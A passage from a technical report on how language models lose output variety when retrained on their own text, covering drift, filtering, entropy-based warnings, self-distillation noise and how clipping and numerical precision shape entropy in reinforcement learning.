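Departures from drift also have causes other than pretraining. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, ran small networks through the same kind of loop, with a known distribution to compare them against. The networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than drift predicts because they smooth, spreading some probability onto items absent from their training data. An autoencoder that generates images lost variety faster than drift predicts because it sharpens, concentrating probability on the most common kinds of image. It started with thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses), and after fifteen rounds it generated only one kind.

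Gilestro reproduced each departure by adding a single parameter to the drift model. For smoothing, the new model mixes the sampled shares with a fixed background distribution, or prior:

new probability = (1 − μ)·(share of the sample) + μ·(prior probability).

For sharpening, it raises the shares to a power and rescales them to sum to one:

new probability ∝ (share of the sample)^(1/T), with the temperature T below 1.

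Even without sampling noise, sharpening and smoothing both change a model that gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with 0.3. With T = 0.9, sharpening raises A's probability from 0.7 to 0.72 after one round and 0.92 after ten. With μ = 0.1 and an even prior, smoothing lowers A's probability from 0.7 to 0.68 after one round and 0.57 after ten. Smoothing keeps both answers in the distribution but doesn't preserve their original probabilities.

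Both are systematic errors. With 10,000 answers per round, sampling noise would typically move A by about 0.005 in one round, a quarter of the shift that this mild sharpening causes. With sixteen answers, it would move A by about 0.11, which would make the sharpening hard to notice.

Le's OPT runs look like smoothing with the pretrained model as the prior. That prior is good, which would explain why the words that return are real words. A small network trained from scratch has no comparable prior and gives probability to things that never occurred in the data. Gilestro therefore warns against judging smoothing networks by how many items survive, since a network can keep every item and still get the proportions wrong. The better measure is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, which penalises the model for giving too little probability to anything that really occurs.

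It is harder to say how much sharpening matters in practice. Gilestro found that the image autoencoder needed about 10% real digits in each round, compared with about 5% real samples in the exact drift model, and attributes the difference to sharpening. But the 10% is the share that kept all thirty kinds of digit, while the 5% is the share that kept 95% of the diversity among 1,000 items, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

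Experiments on a larger image model give stronger evidence that systematic error can matter more than noise. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures for six rounds and varied a dozen settings. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly generation follows the text prompt, had the largest effect. At 7.5 the pictures became oversaturated and filled with repetitive patterns, and at 1.0 they blurred into shapeless images. A setting of 2.5 slowed both kinds of damage on Pokémon drawings. Enlarging the sample by generating several pictures per prompt did not prevent the decline. Yoon and colleagues model the decline as selection that cuts off part of the distribution in each round, so that the average picture keeps moving in one direction while the variance stabilizes.

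### Filters

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, and Le tested how several filters affect variety. In each round the trigram model produced 60,000 tokens and each filter kept 30,000, so the next model always trained on the same amount of text and only the choice of text differed.

| Text kept in each round | Coverage after 12 rounds, Darwin | Growth in perplexity, Darwin |
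|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.20 | 7.7 times |
| Sentences most likely under the model itself | 0.24 | 7.9 times |
| Sentences most likely under a reference model | 0.02 | 11.2 times |
| Sentences whose word sequences best match human text | 0.03 | 107.5 times |
| Sentences with rare words | 0.56 | 12.3 times |

Keeping a random half gives the same result as no filter, so it shows the effect of sampling noise alone. The difference between 0.20 and 0.02 is therefore due to selection. Noise alone would take at least about a hundred rounds to reduce coverage to 0.02, since even words that start with a single copy have a 2% chance of lasting that long.

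The reference model had learned from a separate fifth of the same book, so this filter brought in outside information, yet it did more damage than no filter. Real data evidently does not protect variety if it is used only to score typical sentences above unusual ones. The filter that favoured rare words kept more than half of them, but perplexity grew faster than when a random half of the sentences was kept, because many sentences with rare words are also badly formed.

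Filtering by the model's own likelihood made little difference to the trigram model but badly damaged OPT. After ten rounds, OPT's coverage was 0.05, compared with 0.57 when a random half was kept, and a thousand words of its output contained 267 distinct three-word sequences instead of 940. Le suggests that the two models differ because transformers rank whole lines of text more sharply. A developer who discards a language model's low-probability outputs as a simple quality check is applying this filter.

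### Whether entropy gives an early warning

If rare outputs disappear first, entropy might fall before ordinary validation scores get worse. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tested this on a small transformer trained on simple children's stories, measuring its entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Across five runs, entropy fell below half its starting value in round 4 (median), and perplexity rose permanently above five times its previous low in round 6 (median). Entropy crossed its threshold first in every run.

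The order depends partly on the thresholds, since a fivefold rise in perplexity is much more extreme than a halving of entropy. Zhang also ran GPT-2, which is about the same size as OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and reported the values for each round.

| Round | Entropy, main run | Perplexity, main run | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
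| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the main run, entropy had fallen by 39% by round 3, but perplexity was still better than at the start, so perplexity alone would not have revealed a problem. Zhang's threshold, half the starting entropy, would have given a late warning, because entropy did not fall below it until round 4, when perplexity was already 62% above its starting value. The threshold would also have given a false alarm in the run with 10% real text, where entropy was below it in rounds 2 and 3 but the model recovered and never collapsed.

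Two features of the design make the delay hard to interpret. Zhang sampled the children's stories at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. Both choices sharpen the distribution, so the fall in entropy does not measure neutral drift. The synthetic share of the training text also rose gradually, from 25% in round 1 to 100% in round 4. If the GPT-2 run followed the same schedule, as seems likely from its results, the remaining real text may explain much of the early stability in its perplexity. Le's small transformer trained on only synthetic text from the first copy onwards, and its error on human text rose in every round.

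Zhang also used the entropy readings to control how much synthetic text each round contained. This prevented collapse, and the final perplexity on the children's stories was 11.9. But perplexity ended at 11.6 when the schedule was randomly shuffled, and at 10.9 when synthetic text was held at a constant 27%. The benefit seems to come from using less synthetic text, not from reacting to entropy at the right time.

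*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that in image generators, the entropy of the training set falls sharply over the rounds as the models go from producing new images to copying their training images. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second model to turn a model's outputs into vectors, then tracking how many independent directions those vectors span. Near-duplicate outputs span few directions. The measure doesn't require access to the weights of the model being tracked.

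A usable warning must also raise few false alarms. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) tested detectors on stock-market data and a simulated film recommender, requiring them to raise false alarms in 3% to 7% of normal cases. No detector met this requirement at any setting. Mullett's own detector, at the setting chosen in advance, raised no alarm in any of 35,584 recommender histories that collapsed. These systems are not language models, but nobody appears to have tested entropy warnings for language models in a comparable way.

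### From small models to large ones

The largest language models in these comparisons with drift have about 125 million parameters, and Le's OPT corpora contain 256,000 tokens per round. A pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens is about four million times larger. Since a word's survival time under drift scales with corpus size, sampling noise in a corpus that large would barely affect the words Le tracked. Systematic errors such as sharpening and filtering do not weaken as the corpus grows. They would be the more likely cause if a large model pretrained on earlier models' text lost variety, except for material so rare that it occurs only a few times in the whole corpus.

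Except in the runs that kept every past corpus, Le's experiments also replace the corpus in every round, whereas real corpora mostly accumulate. All of the experiments follow a single line of models, while real corpora mix text from many models and people. Rare-word coverage only counts words, and a model could keep its whole vocabulary but lose all but one way of solving a problem.

Loss of variety from sampling noise is more of a concern after pretraining, when a model may learn from only sixteen of its own answers to a question, few enough for noise to matter. But the small gradient steps usual at this stage slow the drift, so a prediction that assumes the model copies its samples exactly does not directly apply.

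## Updates that are zero on average can still narrow a language model

When developers fine-tune a language model on its own answers, each gradient step makes the sampled answers slightly more likely. Huang and colleagues analyse a loop in which the model draws new samples after every step, which they call iterative self-distillation. In reinforcement learning terms, every answer earns a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour any answer over another.

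Many reinforcement learning methods first subtract the average reward of the sampled answers. Here every answer gets the same reward, so the subtraction would turn every reward into 0 and the weights would never change. The analysis therefore applies directly to fine-tuning on unfiltered samples, and less directly to those methods.

### Why steps that average zero can lower entropy

Let s(y) be the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the weights, which is the direction that raises the probability of answer y fastest. With step size η and m sampled answers, the new weights are

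θ′ = θ + η·[s(y₁) + … + s(yₘ)]/m.

The expected step is zero for any model, so the weights form a martingale. The average of s(y) over the model's own answers is Σ π(y)·s(y), and π(y)·s(y) is the gradient of π(y). The sum is therefore the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

Any single step still moves the weights, with covariance η²F/m, where F is the Fisher information, the average of s(y)·s(y)ᵀ over the model's answers. F is large when small changes in the weights change the answer probabilities a lot.

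For a small step d, the entropy of the new model is approximately

H(θ + d) ≈ H(θ) + (slope of H)·d + ½·dᵀ·(curvature of H)·d.

The slope term averages to zero because d does. The curvature term does not, because d enters it twice and a step has the same effect there as its mirror image. If entropy is concave along every possible step, meaning that its graph bends downwards like a dome, the curvature term is never positive and expected entropy can't rise. Huang and colleagues also bound the size of the fall. If the curvature along every possible step is −μ or lower, then

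expected entropy after the step ≤ entropy before − μ·η²·tr(F)/(2m),

where tr(F) is the average squared length of s(y).

So the guaranteed fall in entropy is proportional to η²/m. Sampling four times as many answers per step cuts it to a quarter. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps covers the same distance and halves the total fall in entropy. An individual step can still raise entropy, for instance when the model happens to sample a rare answer. The theorem also covers only one step at a time, so it implies a long-run fall only if the weights stay in a region where entropy is concave.

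### The same noise with a frozen teacher

A model with two possible answers, A and B, shows what the feedback adds. Each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and z is the logit of A minus the logit of B. The softmax function again gives A a probability of p = 1/(1+e^(−z)). With one sampled answer per step, z moves by +2η(1−p) if the sample is A and by −2ηp if it is B. For p = 0.7 and η = 0.1, those moves are +0.06 and −0.14.

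Suppose a frozen teacher, also at 0.7, supplies the answers instead. When p is 0.7, the student's steps are exactly as noisy as in self-distillation. But once p has moved, the expected step is 2η(0.7 − p), which pulls it back. With η = 0.1, p ends up fluctuating around 0.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, however long training lasts. Self-distillation has no such pull, so after 100 steps p is typically between 0.49 and 0.85, and the range keeps widening.

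On-policy distillation avoids the noise. The student generates the answers and the teacher only scores them, so each sampled gradient is s(y) multiplied by log(teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y). When the two models agree, this logarithm is 0 for every answer, so the sampled gradient is exactly zero whatever the student generates.

Huang and colleagues prove that on-policy distillation also has less noise than copying the teacher's answers when the student is merely close to the teacher. In the two-answer model with the student at 0.72 and the teacher at 0.7, both methods have an expected step of about −0.004. Copying the teacher's answers produces steps of +0.056 or −0.144, while on-policy distillation produces steps of −0.002 or −0.010, both in the right direction.

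The advantage reverses when the student and teacher differ greatly. If the student often gives answers to which the teacher assigns a tiny probability ε, the variance of the on-policy gradient grows as the square of log(1/ε), while the variance from copying the teacher's answers stays bounded.

Huang and colleagues tested both regimes with small models and one random seed. The nearby teachers were copies of the student, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after 50, 100 or 200 steps of reinforcement learning. With each teacher, on-policy distillation beat copying by a point or less on average over three maths benchmarks (26.6 against 26.1 for the 200-step teacher). With a much stronger teacher and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student, the average score rose from 15.3 to 47.5 with copying and fell to 3.2 with on-policy distillation. With the same strong teacher, a different student did about equally well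 under both methods. The results fit the theory of gradient noise, but the two methods also train on different text, which could explain part of the gap.

### Where the concavity condition fails

In the two-answer model, the curvature of entropy as a function of z is

−p(1−p)·[1 − (2p−1)·z].

This is negative only while (2p−1)·z is below 1, which means while the likelier answer has a probability below about 0.82. Beyond that point entropy is convex in z, and random steps raise it on average. Multiplying half the curvature by the variance of a step, 4η²p(1−p), gives the expected change in entropy per step:

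−2η²p²(1−p)²·[1 − (2p−1)·z].

At η = 0.1, entropy changes by an average of about −0.001 nats per step at p = 0.6 and +0.0001 nats at p = 0.9 (a nat is the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural). With sixteen answers per step instead of one, the average fall at p = 0.6 is about 0.00007 nats. At that rate, a thousand steps would remove about 0.07 nats of the model's 0.67.

Under exact refitting, entropy has to fall at every p, because the probabilities p are a martingale and entropy is concave in p. This argument does not hold for gradient steps, where z is the exact martingale and p is a nonlinear function of z. Huang and colleagues prove only that the expected change in p is of order η². The entropy that noise removes is also of order η², so neither term can be ignored.

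For two answers, the neglected change moves the average p towards one half, which raises entropy. The table shows the two effects separately, in millionths of a nat, for η = 0.1 and one answer per step.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Effect of random spread in p | Effect of the shift in average p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1,152 | +93 | −1,059 |
| 0.824 | −421 | +421 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −162 | +285 | +123 |
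| 0.99 | −2 | +9 | +7 |

### Why runs still linger near certainty

In the last two rows, entropy falls when it is high and recovers when it is low, but the steps shrink as the model becomes more certain. The standard deviation of one step in p is about 0.024 at p = 0.6, 0.005 at p = 0.9 and 0.0002 at p = 0.99. A run that gets close to certainty therefore takes a very long time to move away from it, so entropy need not settle at a middling value.

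For a random walk without drift, the time spent around any value of z is inversely proportional to the variance of the steps there. A run therefore spends about 25 times as long around p = 0.99 as around an even split, and about 250 times as long around p = 0.999. As the loop continues, any given run becomes more likely to be close to certainty, and the expected entropy over all runs tends to zero. So in this example Huang and colleagues' long-run conclusion is right even though their condition fails along the way.

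However, no run stays stuck permanently. The steps in z never quite reach zero, and a martingale with bounded steps that never converges must eventually move arbitrarily far in both directions. The model therefore always returns to the neglected answer eventually, whereas exact refitting can remove that answer permanently.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model the noise from small training batches as a Wright–Fisher-type diffusion, a model of genetic drift, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the noise from a finite group of rollouts to genetic drift. Under Wright–Fisher noise, a step at p = 0.99 is about a fifth as large as a step at an even split. Under plain gradient steps on logits, it is less than a hundredth as large. Genetic drift is therefore a good analogy for the cause of the model's drift, but a less accurate guide to its speed when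 p is close to 1.

### Rewarding every answer, then penalising every answer

Huang and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They used plain gradient steps without momentum, as the lemma requires, and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They gave every answer a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so each step in the second version made the sampled answers less likely.

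The theorem predicts the same average fall in entropy for both versions, because reversing the sign of a step leaves its mean at zero and its covariance unchanged. Intuitively, the second version should raise entropy, since the model penalises its most common answers most often. In the two-answer model at p = 0.8, with η = 0.1 and a reward of −1, entropy does rise in four steps out of five, by about 0.009 nats, when the model samples and penalises A. In the fifth it samples B, and entropy falls by about 0.036 nats. These changes nearly cancel, and the average is very slightly negative.

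In the experiments, entropy fluctuated from step to step but trended down over two passes through the data in both versions. With a reward of −1, the decline came from rare, large drops.

The version with −1 is more informative because it rules out some simpler explanations. If entropy fell only because a model samples likely answers more often and so reinforces them more often, it would rise when the sign is reversed. Training software could also break the zero average, for example by limiting the length of a gradient, as many programs do. In the two-answer model at p = 0.9, a limit of 0.1 on the movement of z would cut the rare step of −0.18 to −0.1 and leave the common step of +0.02 unchanged. The average step would then be +0.008 towards the likelier answer, and entropy would fall by about 0.0016 nats per step, over ten times the curvature effect. This bias would also reverse with the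 sign of the reward. A fall in both versions therefore points to something that depends on the square of the step, as the variance does.

This evidence is still thin, because the theorem concerns an average over many possible runs, and all of these runs used one small model and the same random seed. In the two-answer model at p = 0.7, a typical step raises or lowers entropy by 0.016 nats, while the average fall is 0.0006 nats per step. The accumulated fall would take about 800 steps to match the accumulated chance variation. A language model averages over many questions and tokens, which reduces the chance variation, but they share the same weights and so do not vary independently. Large, sudden falls could also mean that penalising a model's ordinary text had pushed it into repetitive output, a different failure from the slow accumulation of small errors. Huang and colleagues also varied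 the learning rate, the batch size and the number of answers per question, and a sharper test would compare the falls across those settings with the predicted η²/m.

### Predicting the effect of one step

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a rule for predicting how an update to a single token changes entropy. If the token has probability p and the model's entropy at that position is H, raising the token's logit lowers entropy when p·(H + log p) is positive and raises entropy when it is negative. Equivalently, reinforcing a token narrows the distribution if p is above e^(−H). If token A has probability 0.7 and token B has probability 0.3, H is 0.61 nats and e^(−H) is 0.54, so reinforcing A narrows the distribution and reinforcing B widens it.

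The rule doesn't conflict with Huang and colleagues' theorem. With η = 0.1, the part of the entropy change proportional to η is −0.0107 nats when A is sampled and +0.0249 nats when B is sampled. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these cancel exactly, so the average fall of 0.0006 nats comes entirely from the curvature term, which the rule for one token leaves out.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that missing term in *Exploration vs Exploitation* for a closely related loop, in which a coin flip gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. A common formula gives the change in entropy as minus the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage, which is its reward compared with the average of its group. Random rewards have no such covariance, so the formula gives zero change. Chen and colleagues find that the missing term can be positive or negative, depending on how skewed the distribution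 is. For two answers, entropy falls on average only while the probability of A is between 0.176 and 0.824, the same limits as in the softmax example.

Their update rule differs in that it divides each answer's push by the answer's probability, so for two answers the variance of a step in z is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). Steps therefore grow instead of shrinking as the model nears certainty, and a run leaves the extremes quickly. Whether zero-mean noise narrows a model in the long run thus depends on how the optimiser scales its steps, and common optimisers match neither idealised rule exactly.

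### On which side of the line language models fall

Chen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 500 maths questions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and estimated their skewness measure for each question. For 358 questions, the distribution was skewed enough that entropy should rise. Entropy did rise when they trained the model on random rewards without clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far an update can change probabilities. This is the clearest evidence that zero-mean updates don't always narrow language models.

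The probabilities of individual tokens are even more skewed. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, measured them as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions. Before reinforcement learning, one token had at least 70% of the probability at 88% of positions, and at least 99% at 63% of positions. After 360 training steps, these figures had risen to 97% and 86% of positions.

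The threshold above which noise raises entropy also changes when there are more than two options. Suppose one token leads and the others share the remaining probability equally. Under plain gradient steps on the logits, expected entropy starts to rise once the leading token's probability passes about 0.82 with one other token, 0.65 with ten and 0.6 with a hundred. By this measure, noise raises entropy at most positions in a language model's output.

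That does not settle what happens to the model as a whole. Changes at nearly certain positions are tiny, and changes at a few undecided positions can outweigh them, for example where a solution could use either of two methods. Loss of variety also matters most at these undecided positions. And because all positions share the same weights, an update for one position changes the others in ways that calculations on separate logits do not capture. Huang and colleagues' theorem allows for shared weights, but it assumes the concavity condition, which the measurements above give little reason to take for granted.

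### Clipping can outweigh the noise

In standard reinforcement learning, a systematic error can easily hide these small effects. GRPO, a widely used method, samples a group of answers to each question and often takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Clipping stops the update from reinforcing a token further once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, typically 20%, since the model sampled the batch, and from penalising a token further once its probability has fallen by more than a set fraction.

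Park and colleagues show that when one token dominates, as it usually does in a pretrained model, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. With random rewards, only clipping contributes to the entropy change at first order in η. The curvature effect is proportional to η², so it is smaller than the clipping effect when steps are small and clipping is active.

To isolate the effect in a real network, Park and colleagues gave identical copies of a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B the same second update, this time with real rewards, and changed only the clipping. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. In full training runs with random rewards and both limits at 20%, entropy fell on average over three seeds. Entropy in Chen and colleagues' model also fell with clipping, and it rose without it.

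Clipping probably doesn't explain Huang and colleagues' runs. It has no effect on the first step after sampling, because the probabilities haven't changed yet. With a reward of −1, only the lower limit could apply, and clipping at that limit raises entropy.

Rewarding correct answers can itself lower entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems and rewarded correct answers. Entropy fell even without clipping, though less than under the default clipping limits. In Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs with random rewards, the same model's entropy rose. The two studies used different training questions, but the reward is the most obvious explanation for the different results. Jin and colleagues trace most of the fall to tokens in answers that scored above their group's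 average.

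## Reinforcement learning towards the model's own correct answers

When the reward depends on an answer key, the average training step is no longer zero. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected gradient is the sum of π(y)·s(y) over the correct answers. Dividing it by the accuracy ρ gives the average of s(y) under the model's distribution restricted to correct answers, π⁺(y) = c(y)·π(y)/ρ. So, on average, the reward moves the model in the same direction as fine-tuning on samples of its own correct answers.

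The link to a target is exact if the distance from it is measured by KL divergence. Every correct answer is 1/ρ times as likely under π⁺ as under π, where ρ is the accuracy, so KL(π⁺‖π) = −log ρ. Matching the target therefore means maximising log ρ, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises ρ. Huang and colleagues note that the two gradients have the same direction for any single question and differ only in how they weight questions. The logarithmic version, used in the MaxRL algorithm, gives a question with an accuracy of 0.1 ten times the weight that ordinary reinforcement learning gives it.

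*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that a model that always repeats one correct solution earns the same expected reward as a model that spreads its probability over a hundred correct solutions. The reward therefore doesn't determine how the model divides probability among correct answers.

### An ideal update keeps the target fixed

Huang and colleagues define the ideal update as the distribution q that maximises expected reward minus β·KL(π‖q), where β sets the cost of moving away from the current model. The solution is

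q(y) = β·π(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since all correct answers have the same reward, the update multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor.

Suppose answers A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and answer C is wrong, with probability 0.6. For β = 0.4, λ is 1.2, and the update doubles the probability of each correct answer and divides C's probability by three. The new probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.8, but A still has three quarters of the probability on correct answers, so π⁺ does not change.

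### Real updates do not

Ordinary gradient steps change π⁺ even without any sampling noise. If each answer has its own logit, a step of size η raises the logit of a correct answer by η·(1 − ρ)·π(y) on average, so likelier answers get a larger push. The logarithm of the ratio between A and B therefore grows by

η·(1 − ρ)·(π(A) − π(B))

in each step. Lochab and colleagues prove a matching result for GRPO. In the example, a long series of very small, noise-free steps that raises accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8 leaves A at 0.68 and B at 0.12. A's share of the correct probability has risen from 75% to 85%, and it reaches 96% by the time accuracy is 99%. This is a systematic error.

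Sampling noise has a separate effect, which is easiest to see if the developers refit the model exactly to its correct answers instead of taking gradient steps. As with any exact refit, the chance that two correct answers differ then falls by a fraction 1/n on average. Here n is the number of correct answers in the group, not all the answers, so it is about six when the model answers sixteen times with an accuracy of 0.4. At an accuracy of 0.05, two thirds of the groups with any correct answer contain exactly one, and an exact refit to that answer would erase every other solution.

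The two effects can also reinforce each other. If A and B start out equally likely, the systematic push between them is zero. But one will get ahead by chance, and the push then widens the gap. In the one-number model from the start of the report, this corresponds to a feedback factor above 1. Lochab and colleagues tested this effect with a small softmax model with three correct outputs. Starting from equal probabilities, GRPO concentrated on whichever correct output had got ahead by chance.

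They describe the loss of the other solutions as irreversible, which is slightly too strong because a softmax probability never reaches zero. But a solution with probability 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups of sixteen answers, and meanwhile it keeps losing probability to the solutions that do appear.

### Splitting entropy by correctness

The probability of a correct answer is ρ·π⁺(y), and its logarithm splits into log ρ and log π⁺(y). Wrong answers split in the same way. Averaging over all answers gives

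H = h(ρ) + ρ·H⁺ + (1 − ρ)·H⁻,

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, H⁺ is the entropy among correct answers and H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones. The table applies this to a model that starts with 2 nats among its correct answers and 6 among its wrong ones.

| Case | h(ρ) | ρ·H⁺ | (1 − ρ)·H⁻ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: accuracy 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3.60 | 5.07 |
| Accuracy rises to 0.8, H⁺ stays at 2 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
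| Accuracy stays at 0.4, H⁺ falls to 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 3.60 | 4.47 |

In the middle row, total entropy falls by 1.8 nats although the correct answers stay just as varied, because the model gives fewer wrong answers and these are more varied than correct ones. In the last row, the entropy among correct answers falls by three quarters, but total entropy falls by only 0.6 nats. Total entropy is therefore a poor measure of how far the target has degraded, and comparing it between two models makes sense only if their accuracy is similar.

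Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base as in the example: the entropy among wrong answers was usually several times higher than among correct ones, and both were far above h(ρ), which cannot exceed 0.69 nats. This may help explain why earlier studies found a nearly linear relationship between entropy and accuracy.

Real training also changes the distributions within each group. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher average token probabilities to both its correct and its wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. Since the model became more confident in its wrong answers, H⁻ probably fell too.

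Developers sometimes add a reward for entropy to keep it from falling. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, ended higher than without the bonus. So accuracy can improve without a net loss of entropy. But the bonus rewards entropy among correct and wrong answers alike. In the example, keeping the total at 5.07 nats at an accuracy of 0.8 would take an extra 2.2 nats among correct answers or an extra 8.9 among wrong ones, and only the first would help.

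Jin and colleagues also found that entropy predicts performance inconsistently. Its rank correlation with pass@64 was 0.59 on the AMC 2023 maths problems but −0.19 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where its rank correlation with average accuracy was −0.89.

### Estimation variance and advantage baselines

Many papers call a large fall in total entropy "entropy collapse", and they disagree about its cause. Huang and colleagues attribute part of it to estimation variance. They support this by ablating advantage baselines, which reduce that variance.

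An advantage baseline is a number, usually the group's average reward, that the training software subtracts from every reward. Because s(y) averages zero over the model's answers, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, but it does change the noise. If s(y) has about the same length for every answer, the average squared size of a sampled gradient falls from ρ to ρ(1 − ρ), a tenfold reduction at an accuracy of 0.9 but only 10% at 0.1. When every answer in a group is correct, the baseline removes the noisy self-distillation step described in the last section.

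Huang and colleagues trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K, sampling four answers per question. Entropy fell less with a baseline than without one. The runs in their ablations eventually reached similar training rewards, so a difference in accuracy does not explain the final gap in entropy.

This is the most direct test of the variance explanation in reinforcement learning, but it has weaknesses. The published runs used one random seed and the optimiser AdamW, which scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradient, so a less noisy gradient also changes how far the model moves towards the reward. The runs also shifted the rewards so that wrong answers received a negative reward. If the rewards were +1 and −1, as seems likely, the baseline would have made almost no difference on questions the model answered correctly about half the time.

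### Reinforcing tokens that are already likely

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) emphasise a different cause, the covariance between log-probability and advantage described in the last section, which would remain even with an infinite sample. Entropy falls when this covariance is positive, as it often is after pretraining because a good model tends to favour correct answers from the start.

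Their experiments compared GRPO with RLOO, a method that uses each batch for a single update and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. The model trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while the one trained with RLOO lost considerably less. Both methods reinforce likely tokens, but GRPO amplified this by passing over each batch twice in many smaller updates.

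Jin and colleagues tested one, two and four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster under standard clipping and rise faster with a higher upper clipping limit, so the number of updates affected the speed of the change but not its direction. More updates also raised average accuracy on the maths benchmarks by less than one point and lowered pass@64. Entropy tended to end lower when the training questions were fewer or more alike.

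### Clipping and numerical precision

When Jin and colleagues changed only the clipping limits, raising the upper one from 20% to 28%, entropy increased during training instead of collapsing. Loosening the lower limit to 28% produced the steepest fall, and tightening it to 12% slowed the fall. These results agree with the effects that Park and colleagues isolated in single updates. But clipping cannot be the only cause of the fall, because entropy also fell in Jin and colleagues' unclipped run, described earlier.

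Low numerical precision can interfere with clipping. Many training systems store the model's outputs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding the log-probabilities in this format makes the ratio of new to old probability too high on average. The ratio therefore reaches the upper clipping limit too early and the lower limit too late, and both errors lower entropy. They also measured how often tokens hit each limit and found the same pattern.

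The average error seems too small to matter much by itself. A token with a probability of 0.007 has a log-probability of about −5, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.03 apart. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, the ratio is too high by less than 0.01% on average, compared with a limit of 20%.

In practice, though, the change in precision had a large effect. Petrenko and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with the higher upper limit, to train Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, where a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates apps. Entropy collapsed at first, but it rose rapidly once they fixed the rounding and trained in float16, which has more significant digits. They made both changes together, so it is unclear which mattered more, but the result suggests that some published cases of entropy collapse were artefacts of number formats.

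The evidence is strongest for clipping, because changing one clipping setting can reverse the trend in entropy. Reinforcement of likely tokens best explains the decline that remains without clipping. Estimation variance probably contributes, but no experiment has measured how much. Most of these studies report only total entropy, so part of each decline may reflect higher accuracy.

### Failures with rising entropy

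Both low entropy and rising entropy can be warning signs. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward collapsed, falling by more than half within fifty steps and staying down. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on two datasets each, the collapse coincided with a sharp rise in entropy.

To test whether the rise in entropy contributed to the failure, they estimated how each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates with the largest predicted increases. Training then remained stable in all four settings. When they also removed the updates with the largest predicted decreases, the reward collapsed earlier than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, it collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500. This rules out the explanation that filtering helps by making training weaker.

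YSS and colleagues deliberately chose configurations that collapse, with four updates per batch, so their results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The results do show that raising entropy is not always safe. Some updates that lower entropy are part of learning to answer correctly.

### What repeated attempts reveal

A more practical measure of lost variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset for twenty epochs (passes through the data), with eight answers per question. The table compares the original model with one trained by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

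| Benchmark | Pass@1, original | Pass@256, original | Pass@256, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

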